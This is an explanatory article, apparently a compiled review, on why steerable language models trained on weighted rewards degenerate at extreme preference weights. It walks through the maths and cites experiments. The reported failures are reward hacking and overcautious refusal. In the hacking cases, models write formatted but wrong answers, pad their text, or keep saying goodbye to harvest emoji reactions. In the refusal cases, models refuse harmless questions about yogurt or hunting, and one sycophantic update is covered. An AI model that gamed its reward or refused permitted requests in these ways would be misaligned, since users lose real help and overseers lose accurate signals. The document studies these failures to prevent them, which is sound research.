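# Degenerate outputs of steerable language models at extreme and extrapolated preference weights

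## What preference weights are and which settings count as extreme

A steerable language model lets its user set the relative importance of several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or accuracy and brevity. The user does this with a list of numbers called preference weights. The weights are normally non-negative and sum to 1, so (0.8, 0.2) gives the first objective four times the weight of the second. Degenerate outputs become more likely when one objective has all the weight, and even more likely when a weight is negative or above 1.

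Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to balance harmlessness and helpfulness, then asked it which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear, and described hunting as exciting. With the weight split equally, it produced much the same list, with advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, the output was "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

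The first two answers differ only in that one includes a caution. The third is a refusal, and it isn't obvious whether the model malfunctioned or correctly followed the setting.

### From weights to a distribution over responses

Training needs a score for each objective. The score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained to read a request and a response and return a number that stands in for human judgement on that objective. Some rewards are calculated with a formula instead. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) scored brevity on maths problems by giving each correct answer 1 − length/256 and each wrong answer 0. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

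The weights then combine the scores into a single weighted reward. For a request x and a response y,

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

where each r is one objective's reward and each w its weight. Mathematicians call the set of ordinary weights a simplex. With two objectives it is a line segment running from (1, 0) to (0, 1); with three it is a filled triangle, and each corner of the triangle stands for a single objective.

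Preference weights reflect the relative importance of rewards only if the rewards share a scale. In the maths task of Kim and colleagues, raw helpfulness scores ran from about −25 to 11 and brevity scores from 0 to 0.73. With equal weights on the raw scores, helpfulness would have varied about fifty times as widely as brevity, so Kim and colleagues rescaled both to a common range. Even on a common scale, the effect of a weight is hard to predict. They warn that a user who thinks helpfulness matters three times as much as harmlessness may not get the behaviour they had in mind by setting the weights to (0.75, 0.25).

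Maximizing R alone tends to ruin the text. Training therefore keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which optimization starts, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) explains. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives to response y for prompt x, and p₀(y|x) the reference model's probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's responses. Training maximizes the average weighted reward minus a KL penalty, which is β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

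If training could search over every possible distribution, the best one would have a closed form. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, state it for one reward, and Lee and colleagues for a weighted sum:

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The first factor is the response's probability under the reference model. This is much higher for an ordinary fluent answer than for gibberish, and a response that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

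When β is 0.2, the value Lee and colleagues used, the second factor multiplies a response's odds against another response by e⁵, about 148, for each extra point of weighted reward. When β is 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A real language model has far too many possible responses for this sum to be computed. Training only approximates the formula.

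The formula also shows how bad text can become likely. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so the first factor rarely rules out bad text and only makes it much less likely than good text. If a reward model scores some bad text highly and R/β is large enough, the second factor can outweigh that difference.

### Direction and strength

In the logarithm of the closed form, each objective's reward has the coefficient w/β. Two different adjustments, which are easy to confuse, can change these coefficients.

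Moving weight from one objective to another changes the mixture of qualities the model is steered towards. Multiplying every weight by the same constant c keeps the mixture but changes the strength of the steering, because each coefficient becomes cw/β, the same as if β were divided by c. The weights (2, 2) therefore give the same balance as (0.5, 0.5), with a quarter of the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues build their method on this identity. They train a model once at β = 0.1 and apply a multiplier λ during generation, so that λ = 10 approximates a model trained at β = 0.01.

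The two adjustments are not fully separate even on the simplex. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) changes the direction, but it also doubles the coefficient on the first reward, from 0.5/β to 1/β. With ten objectives, moving from equal weights to a single objective multiplies the favoured coefficient by ten. Full weight on one objective therefore removes the others from the sum and gives the remaining one its largest coefficient on the simplex.

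Requiring weights to sum to 1 does not limit their strength if negative weights are allowed. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (2, −1) to (5, −4). Each pair sums to 1, but at (5, −4) the helpfulness reward has five times the coefficient it has at (1, 0), and the negative weight steers the model toward responses that score badly on harmlessness.

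### Where the weights act

Weights can enter a system at its input, in its parameters or in its next-token scores.

Lee and colleagues state the preference weights at the start of the prompt, in a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the model to act on them. A conditioned policy is a single model that receives the weights either in its prompt or through its parameters.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, apply the preference weights to the model's parameters. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the base model, trains one small set of additional parameters per objective, and adds these sets to the base in proportion to the preference weights. An older approach trains a separate expert for each objective, then merges the experts' parameters.

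Shi and colleagues also start with one expert per objective but keep the experts separate. At every step, each expert scores the candidates for the next token, and the method combines these scores using the weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) gives this some mathematical support by deriving that the closed-form optimum for several rewards factors into single-reward optima. Taking logarithms turns this product of probabilities into a weighted sum.

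### Interior, corner and extrapolated settings

An interior setting gives every objective some positive weight. A corner weight gives one objective weight 1 and all the others 0. An extrapolated weight lies outside the range of weights used in training, or outside the span of the models being combined. It is usually a negative coefficient or a coefficient above 1.

Lee and colleagues point out that when all weights are positive, a model that maximizes the weighted reward cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. This guarantee fails at corners, where at least one objective has zero weight. The model might be able to improve on that objective without losing on the others, but doing so would not raise the weighted reward, so a model trained purely for helpfulness can be more harmful than helpfulness requires. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025)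 excludes corners by requiring every weight to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes an "infinite coefficient" setting for choosing training examples, which gives one criterion absolute priority without discarding the rest. This setting keeps the candidate responses that score best on the favoured criterion, then uses the remaining reward to choose among them. The other objectives therefore break ties, whereas at a true corner only the reference model's probabilities separate tied responses.

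Whether a corner also counts as extrapolation depends on the method. Rewarded Soups, a merging method that Lee and colleagues use as a baseline, trains its experts at the corners, so a request for (1, 0) returns the first expert unchanged. Bone Soups, a later merging method, trains its experts at skewed interior weights, such as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Writing (1, 0) as a linear combination of those two points requires merging coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, which puts the merged model well outside the range between the two trained models.

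For conditioned policies, the boundary is less clear because it depends on how often training sampled the region. Lee and colleagues tested several sampling schemes, including one that draws weights mostly from the middle of the simplex. Under that scheme, fewer than one draw in a thousand puts more than 0.9 on a given objective, compared with one in ten under uniform sampling. The corners are still within range, but the model trains on almost no weights near them. Karouzos and Aletras start training at (0.5, 0.5) and gradually widen the range, so lopsided weights get less training than balanced ones.

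### Degenerate output and output that is merely extreme

Output is degenerate when it fails as a response under every sensible reading of the request. Extreme settings should produce extreme answers, so an extreme answer is not necessarily degenerate. For example, a correct one-word reply is acceptable when the user has put all the weight on brevity.

Shi and colleagues gave two systems a question about arson at preference weights of (5, −4). The system that combined the experts' next-token scores produced fluent, harmful text, while the one that merged the experts' parameters repeated the word "Start" over and over. The weight of −4 on harmlessness steers the output toward harmful text, so the first response is consistent with the setting. The second is degenerate because it doesn't answer the question. The first is still the less safe of the two, so degeneracy has to be judged separately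 from safety.

Refusals are harder to classify. Declining to discuss hunting is an overcautious but recognizable reading of "harmlessness above all". But Lee and colleagues also found that models trained on a general assistant dataset, when set heavily towards harmlessness, refused to answer questions such as what health benefits yogurt has. The harmlessness scorer used in training rewarded those refusals, but a second harmlessness scorer, not used in training, penalized them. Such blanket refusal is degenerate because even a user who cares only about avoiding harm has no reason to want it.

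It is also a case of reward hacking, meaning that the model raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In a toy example, Liu and colleagues rewarded a summarizer solely for keeping its output between 40 and 50 tokens. A model could earn the full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length, and in their tests the quality of the summaries fell as the length reward rose. The brevity formula of Kim and colleagues guards against a similar trick by requiring the answer to be correct, since otherwise the easiest way to be brief would be to give a short wrong answer. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports discarding training runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because large divergences had tended to accompany repetitive, reward-hacking text.

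Bloat is extra text that a model writes because longer answers score higher. It is a natural risk when a helpfulness reward favours detailed answers. Kim and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any response that reached the length limit before finishing, which discourages endless answers.

Extreme weights raise the risk of incoherent text, but incoherence doesn't prove that a setting was extreme, because it can also occur at ordinary weights. When Liu and colleagues raised λ to 10, words began to run together in the model's warning against making fake credit cards. In another test, at λ = 5, the model copied a list of arguments verbatim instead of rewriting it as prose, and added stray characters. Kim and colleagues asked a system that combines next-token scores whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. Even at the ordinary setting of (0.5, 0.5), the answer contained the non-word "welfDescriptor"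 and ended with a programmer's comment marking the end of the output.

In the last form of failure, the model ignores the weight. Each answer may look fine on its own, so the failure shows only when answers are compared across settings. Karouzos and Aletras measure it by the span, the gap between the highest and lowest average score on an objective as the weight varies. On one nine-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix had a helpfulness span of 1.93, while a policy that read its weights from the prompt had a span of 0.30. A small span is not always a failure, because the objectives may barely conflict. When Lee and colleagues paired two such summarization rewards, their model wrote nearly identical summaries at every weight. Even separate models trained for each weight had only slightly different scores on that pair, so there was little trade-off for any weight to control.

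## Why full weight on one objective invites reward hacking

Every reward model overrates some bad responses. When the weights are spread across objectives, such a response often scores poorly on the others, so its weighted total stays low. A corner weight puts full weight on one objective and multiplies the other scores by zero. If that objective's reward model is the one that overrates the response, the total consists only of the inflated score.

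### What a zero weight takes away

Suppose a reward equals the quality it should measure plus some error. Training uses only the sum, so a point of error raises a response's probability as much as a point of quality.

The errors also tend to grow as training continues. A reward model learns from human judgements of a limited set of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimization can shift the language model towards responses that were rare in that set or missing from it. The reward model had little data to learn from for these responses. The resulting text can be repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style.

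Other objectives can limit such errors only if their scores move in the opposite direction. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores usually do. When Lee and colleagues scored responses from a model they had not optimized for either objective, the two reward models ranked only 26% of response pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A change that raises one score therefore usually lowers the other, and at ordinary weights that loss limits how far training can raise either score.

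When an objective has zero weight, the reward model for the other objective may still penalise it. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, identified neurons in reward models associated with each objective. These neurons promoted the behaviour they were associated with and often suppressed the opposing one. A harmlessness reward model may therefore give helpful content a lower score, and with helpfulness weighted at zero, no helpfulness reward offsets that penalty.

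### An example with three responses

Take a request for instructions on resetting a router, and suppose that the model can give only three answers. The sound answer lists the steps. The bloated one buries the same steps in paragraphs of padding, which the helpfulness reward model mistakes for thoroughness. The third is a single word that helps nobody. Their scores on the helpfulness proxy and on concision are:

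- sound answer: (0.7, 0.7)
- bloated answer: (0.9, 0.2)
- one-word answer: (0.0, 1.0)

If helpfulness has weight w and concision has weight 1 − w, the weighted reward is 0.7 for the sound answer at every w, 0.2 + 0.7w for the bloated answer, and 1 − w for the one-word answer.

| w | Sound | Bloated | One-word | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.00 | One-word |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.70 | Tie: sound and one-word |
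| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Sound |
| 0.714 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.29 | Tie: sound and bloated |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Bloated |

The bloated answer scores 0.2 higher than the sound one on helpfulness and 0.5 lower on concision. It wins when 0.2w > 0.5(1 − w), which means w must be above 5/7, or about 0.714. The one-word answer scores 0.3 higher than the sound one on concision and 0.7 lower on helpfulness, so it wins when w is below 0.3. Between those two weights the sound answer wins, although it doesn't have the top score on either objective.

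The model fails for different reasons at the two extreme weights. At w = 1, the scorer wrongly rates padding as helpful. At w = 0, the scorer correctly rates a one-word answer as maximally concise, but concision alone is a poor measure of a good answer. A more accurate scorer could therefore fix the first failure but not the second.

### Corner optima that waste free improvements

A fourth answer in the example could score (0.9, 0.6). It matches the bloated answer on the helpfulness proxy and is far more concise, but at w = 1 the two tie at 0.9.

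An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It is weakly Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better on every objective. The bloated answer is only weakly Pareto-optimal, because the fourth answer is equally helpful and more concise. As Lee and colleagues point out, a corner weight guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, since it doesn't reward improvements on the other objectives, even when they don't reduce helpfulness. Equally helpful answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, so if the bloated answer was twice as likely as the fourth there, it stays twice as likely.

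Any positive weight on concision breaks the tie, but a small weight has almost no effect in practice. At w = 0.99, the fourth answer leads by 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004. With β = 0.2, that lead multiplies the fourth answer's odds against the bloated answer by about 1.02.

Objectives often compete for a limited resource, so optimizing one can make a neglected one worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyses an optimizer whose proxy covers only some of the attributes that people care about. It proves that if the process converges and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, the omitted attributes end at their lowest possible values. The optimizer keeps moving resources away from them because doing so always raises the proxy a little. Detail and concision compete in a similar way in text, since each extra sentence of detail makes the text less concise. A language model under a KL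 penalty will normally stop well before the omitted attributes reach their minimum, so the theorem describes the direction of the pressure better than it describes where training ends.

### Refusals when harmlessness dominates

Refusing is the simplest way to avoid saying anything harmful. Lee and colleagues' model refused the hunting question on a true corner request, with full weight on harmlessness. The scorer can correctly rate that refusal highly because it contains nothing harmful. This is the same kind of failure as the one-word answer.

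The refusals of harmless questions, such as the one about yogurt, come from a scoring error. They undermine even the objective given the most weight. According to reward models not used in training, settings that weighted harmlessness heavily got worse on harmlessness as well as on helpfulness. Lee and colleagues found this with every method they compared on that dataset, so it is unlikely to come from any one way of applying the weights.

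At the opposite extreme, with full weight on helpfulness, the answer about hunting was fluent and on topic. This is some evidence that full weight on one objective doesn't always ruin the text. But Lee and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for padding.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) report larger numbers on refusal from a merging experiment in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They fine-tuned four models from the same starting model. One learned to be helpful and one to be harmless, while the other two learned to be unhelpful and harmful from the same data with the labels swapped. They subtracted the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's to get a helpfulness vector, and the harmful model's from the harmless model's to get a harmlessness vector. They then added both vectors to the starting model, each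 with a merging coefficient of 1.

They did this once with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of ranked responses and needs no reward model, and once with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains against a reward model. To measure refusal, they had GPT-4o rate answers from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal). They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that seldom call for a refusal.

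| Starting model | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | DPO | 1.385 | 3.585 | 0.164 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | PPO | 1.888 | 5.475 | 0.707 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DPO | 2.003 | 3.250 | 0.101 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | PPO | 2.474 | 5.926 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 1.342 | 2.465 | 0.263 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 0.317 | 3.110 | 0.825 |

On all three models, the PPO vectors scored higher on harmlessness and refused far more often. On the two LLaMA models they also scored higher on helpfulness, which is odd for models that refuse most ordinary questions. The helpfulness scores come from a different and broader set of prompts than the refusal rates, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but the pattern suggests that the helpfulness scorer penalized refusals too little.

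These models merge single-objective experts with both objectives at full strength, so they do not directly show how a model responds to a request for full weight on one objective. They are still relevant to that case because each expert was trained on only one objective, and the excess refusals persisted even after Liang and colleagues added a full helpfulness vector.

Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is reward hacking, in the form of over-optimization for harmlessness. But the PPO and DPO vectors also differ in how consistent they are across training runs. PPO harmlessness vectors from three random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.208, compared with 0.999 for the DPO vectors, where 1 means identical directions. The merging method also seems to matter a great deal. Rewarded Soups, which averages PPO-trained helpfulness and harmlessness experts instead of adding full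 vectors, had a refusal score of only 0.189 on the same questions, so PPO training alone can't explain a score of 0.698.

### Bloat, repetition and empty politeness

Removing one reward from a working combination is the most direct way to see what that reward contributed. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, using a model that answered questions from supplied passages. They trained it on a combination of three rewards. The relevance reward penalized irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text, the factuality reward penalized unsupported sentences, and the completeness reward penalized missing information. Good answers were about 65 words long.

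Removing the relevance reward made the answers extremely long, with text copied from the passages, while removing the completeness reward made them concise but incomplete. The relevance reward had favored shorter answers and the completeness reward longer ones, so removing either shifted length in the direction the other favored. This happened even though each run kept two rewards and a KL penalty.

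*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cites 2024 research in which longer responses accounted for most of the reward gained in helpfulness training. In that research, a reward for length alone recovered most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. In its own experiments, the 2026 paper measures helpfulness by word count but caps the reward at 150 words, so that further padding adds no reward.

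The clearest case of repetition comes from a run with a single reward. *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (2024) used PPO to make summaries of Reddit posts more entertaining. Some of the summaries consisted of one crude, self-deprecating phrase, repeated. The reward model scored two of these at 5.40 and 7.75. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated one such summary more repetitive and less witty than the reference summary. The reward model had apparently learned to score crude self-mockery as entertaining, and no other reward penalized the repetition.

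Training can also make answers too short. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) trained a multimodal model (one that handles both images and text) on accuracy alone. The accuracy reward rose steadily, but the responses shrank and were often incomplete. Adding a penalty for wrong answers shorter than the shortest correct one stabilized response length.

A brevity term can have the same effect even when its weight is small. *OrderGrad* (2026) warns that a length penalty can lead to degenerate short outputs on maths problems. Its baseline gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts up to 0.2 for length. It trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the rewards differ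 only by length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the length weight, whatever its size, so the model is pushed towards short answers as strongly as if brevity were the only objective.

Empty politeness appeared in a production system. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They kept the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tried three weights for the Love reward. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

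| Love weight | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both trained models learned to end conversations. They each asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and when a user typed gibberish, the model with the highest Love weight said goodbye turn after turn.

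The Love reward made up less than a quarter of the total weight in that model. But Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts, so only the Love reward scored responses to prompts from the Love set, and the helpfulness reward could not penalize a needless goodbye. On those prompts, the effect was much like putting full weight on the Love reward.

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so eager to please that the company began withdrawing it after three days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's offline tests and user trials had mostly looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal that had kept such behaviour in check. The case is an example of lost counter-pressure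 in a widely used product, but OpenAI didn't publish the reward weights, so it can't show how far the balance had to shift.

### How research on overoptimization has changed

Early work mostly studied a single reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) summarizes what became the standard picture, which Gao and colleagues described in 2023. As optimization continues, the reward keeps rising, while an independent measure of quality rises for a time and then falls. Later analysis found that, under a flawed reward, quality can also improve steadily or decline from the start.

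Researchers responded to reward hacking with remedies such as ensembles of reward models and training that treats some goals as constraints. Using several rewards also seemed to offer some protection, since a response would have to exploit flaws in all of them. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that this protection can be weak, because an objective can lose its influence even when its weight is nonzero.

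Reward hacking can arise when some reward scores vary more than others. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO mainly optimizes the rewards that vary most and tends to ignore those that vary little. In a translation task, training raised the readability score but neglected whether the translation matched the source. Automatically rescaling each reward prevented this.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found reward hacking in a model trained on maths problems with equal weights on three sensible rewards, for accuracy, correct format and controlled length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Format and length are easier to learn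 than mathematics, and once nearly every sampled answer is wrong, training has few correct ones to reinforce.

On three maths benchmarks, equal weights lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 55.9% to 37.5%. Yuan and colleagues then raised the weight of whichever reward was lagging during training, and accuracy reached 60.7%, though correct formatting fell from 94% to 70%. Equal weights did not harm a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, perhaps because it had less mathematical skill to lose. Its accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%.

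Wahi describes the same problem in systems whose parameters never change. In one case, a revised prompt adopted the vocabulary an AI judge favoured, which raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system was no more precise at finding defects, which was its task.

Together, the newer results make corner weights look less exceptional. Putting all the weight on one objective guarantees that the others have no influence, but they can also lose their influence by accident at ordinary weights.

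### Would a stronger KL penalty help?

In the router example, β determines whether full weight on one objective makes the bloated answer more likely than the sound one. Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to give the sound answer. At w = 1 the bloated answer scores 0.2 higher, so the closed form multiplies its odds against the sound answer by exp(0.2/β). With β at 0.2, the factor is about 2.7, and the sound answer is still about seven times as likely as the bloated one. With β at 0.02, the factor is about 22,000, and the bloated answer becomes roughly 1,100 times as likely as the sound one. The two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.067.

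However, the penalty doesn't separate real improvements from exploits. Two responses with the same reward and the same probability under the reference model end up equally likely, even if one is excellent and the other is padding. A larger β holds back improvements as well as exploits, so a user who puts full weight on one objective gets output close to the reference model's.

The protection the penalty gives depends mostly on how rare the bad text was to begin with. If a response starts out a million times less likely than a sound answer, the reward model would have to overrate it by about 2.8 points at β = 0.2 to make it the more likely of the two, but by only 0.28 points at β = 0.02. Gibberish is usually rarer still, so a firm penalty works fairly well against it unless the reward model makes enormous errors, as some may. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas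 and Garriga-Alonso whose title states that a KL penalty does not fix reward errors with heavy tails, meaning errors whose extreme values are not rare enough.

Fluent failures are much harder to stop this way because the reference model already produces them fairly often. Wahi notes more generally that a small shift is enough to exploit an error close to the starting model. In the Meta experiment, "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses even though Han and colleagues trained with a KL penalty. A change of that size requires a KL divergence from the baseline of only about 0.017 nats.

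Refusals are similar. If a model refused one time in ten and a scorer always ranked refusals first, sampling 16 responses and keeping the top-scoring one would return a refusal 81% of the time. Wahi quotes a bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the divergence that such selection from n samples can cause, or about 1.8 for 16 samples. By comparison, the researchers who discarded training runs for excessive divergence set their limit at 20. The yogurt refusals, too, came from training with β at 0.2.

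### Would a better reward model help?

A better reward model would help where the scorer is wrong. If the helpfulness model in the router example gave the bloated answer 0.65 instead of 0.9, the sound answer would win at w = 1. The yogurt refusals would probably become rarer too, since a second harmlessness scorer already penalizes them. Wahi points out that a scorer does no harm if it rates every response too high by the same amount, because the ranking stays correct.

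Even so, reward models may need to be more accurate than ordinary tests reveal. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the Love reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of real Love reactions. But none of those versions had been trained on the Love reward, so the test couldn't show how accurate the scores would remain under optimization. In a sense they did remain accurate, because users left more Love reactions, but those reactions were a poor measure of whether a conversation was useful.

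*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why small errors in a reward can matter so much. It studies a simple decision problem in which an agent can reach a goal through an intermediate step. If the reward gives even slight credit for the step itself, the best policy can be to stay there and collect that credit indefinitely. Detail in an answer is also a means to an end, and a scorer that gives a little credit for each new detail rewards the model for continuing to add more.

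Making a scorer more accurate doesn't help with qualities its objective leaves out. A perfect concision scorer would still give the one-word answer the highest score, and a perfect harmlessness scorer could still score a refusal above a list of game animals. Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together often did worse than models trained on one of them, so building the missing qualities into a single reward model may not solve the problem.

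Another option is to use the neglected objective as a condition instead of a weight. Han and colleagues suggest, as future work, counting the Love reward only when a response scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn the reward when the user is really leaving.

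## Why small changes of weight can produce large changes of behaviour

In the router example, the highest-scoring answer changes at w = 0.3 and again at about 0.714. A KL penalty smooths both changes, because every answer keeps some probability on either side of these weights. How abruptly the output changes near them depends on β and on how far apart the competing answers' scores are.

### How fast the optimum moves

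With two objectives, the weighted reward w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂ equals r₂ + w(r₁ − r₂). Call r₁ − r₂ the gap of a response. Raising w by a small amount h multiplies the numerator of the closed form by exp(h · gap/β), so responses with a large gap gain on the others. Taking the logarithm of the closed form and differentiating gives

d log p(y|x)/dw = (gap of y − mean gap)/β

The mean gap comes from the normalizing sum Z(x) and is the average gap over the model's own responses to prompt x at the current weight. A response becomes more likely as w rises if its gap is above this average, and less likely if it is below.

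The same step gives the rate of change for the average of any score f:

d mean(f)/dw = Cov(f, r₁ − r₂)/β

The covariance is positive when responses with a high f also tend to have a large gap. If f is the gap itself, the covariance becomes a variance:

d mean(r₁ − r₂)/dw = Var(r₁ − r₂)/β

At the exact optimum, the mean gap between the first objective's reward and the second's changes with the first objective's weight, w, at a rate equal to the variance of the gap divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so increasing w never reduces the mean gap. If all the likely responses have the same gap, changing w has no effect. If their gaps differ widely and β is small, a slight change in w has a large effect. For example, when the gap has a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.2, the mean gap rises at a rate of 5 per unit of w, or about 0.5 for a step of 0.1.

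These formulas describe one prompt at a time. They also suggest a check that needs samples from only one setting. A developer can score the sampled responses on both objectives and divide the variance of the gap between the two scores by β. The result is an estimate because training only approximates the closed form.

### Two kinds of answer and a small β

The variance is greatest when the model's responses are split between two distinct kinds. Suppose the first kind has share s, the second has share 1 − s, and their gaps differ by Δ. As the weight w increases, s changes at the rate s(1 − s)Δ/β. It follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat when one kind dominates and steepest when the two are equally likely. Raising s from 10% to 90% takes a change in w of about 4.4β/Δ.

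In the router example, the sound answer has a gap of 0 and the bloated one a gap of 0.7. If the reference model gives all three answers the same probability, the closed form yields these shares for the bloated answer:

| β | Share at w = 0.65 | Share at w = 0.75 | Change in w for 10% to 90%, against the sound answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 51% | 1.26 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 62% | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 92% | 0.06 |

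At β = 0.2, switching the behaviour completely would take a larger change in weight than the ordinary range allows, so the user sees the output change gradually. At β = 0.01, the same two weight settings give almost entirely different output.

Unequal reference probabilities change the weight at which the switch happens, but not the range of weights it spans. If the reference model gives a higher probability to the sound answer, the bloated one overtakes it at a higher w, but the curve is just as steep around that point.

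### When more weight lowers the score

Raising the weight on an objective can lower its score, even at the exact optimum. By the covariance formula, the mean of r₁ changes with its weight at the rate Cov(r₁, r₁ − r₂)/β, which equals (Var(r₁) − Cov(r₁, r₂))/β. This rate is negative whenever the covariance of the two rewards exceeds the variance of the first.

If r₂ = 2·r₁, both rewards measure the same quality, but the second uses a scale twice as wide. The weighted reward is then (2 − w)·r₁. Raising w from 0 to 1 halves the coefficient on r₁, and the mean of r₁ falls at the rate Var(r₁)/β. For example, if two answers start out equally likely, with r₁ values of 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, the better answer's share falls from 98% at w = 0 to 88% at w = 1.

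With positive weights, raising w can lower the mean of r₁ at the exact optimum only if there is a KL penalty. The penalty acts like an extra objective, so the optimum moves back towards the reference model as the reward weakens. Even then, the mean of r₁ can fall only if the mean of r₂ falls at least as fast, because raising w never reduces the mean of r₁ − r₂.

Putting both rewards on a common scale removes the problem in this example. More generally, if the two rewards have equal variances over the model's responses, their covariance can't exceed either variance, so neither reward's mean falls when its weight rises. But rescaling based on the reference model's responses may not keep the variances equal once training has changed the model.

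### Without a KL penalty

As β approaches zero, the switch in the router example narrows to a single point. The best answer is then the one with the highest weighted reward, and we can use geometry to explain where the jumps occur.

Each possible outcome is a point on a graph, with r₁ on one axis and r₂ on the other. The Pareto-optimal outcomes form the Pareto front. All points with the same weighted reward lie on a straight line, which tilts as w changes. Maximizing the weighted reward means moving this line outwards as far as possible while it still touches an attainable point.

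Where the front bulges outwards, the point of contact slides smoothly along it as w changes. Along a flat stretch, the line touches every point at one particular weight, so the optimum jumps from one end to the other as w passes that weight. Where the front curves inwards, the line touches only the two ends, and no weight selects a point between them. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for why weighted sums reach all parts of the front only when it is convex. The paper deals with objectives to be minimized, so its convex front corresponds to one that bulges outwards when rewards are maximized.

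If a mediocre answer that scores 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on concision replaces the sound answer in the router example, no weight makes the mediocre answer the best. Neither of the other two answers beats it on both objectives, but it lies just below the line joining their scores. The optimum therefore jumps straight from the one-word answer to the bloated answer at w = 0.47.

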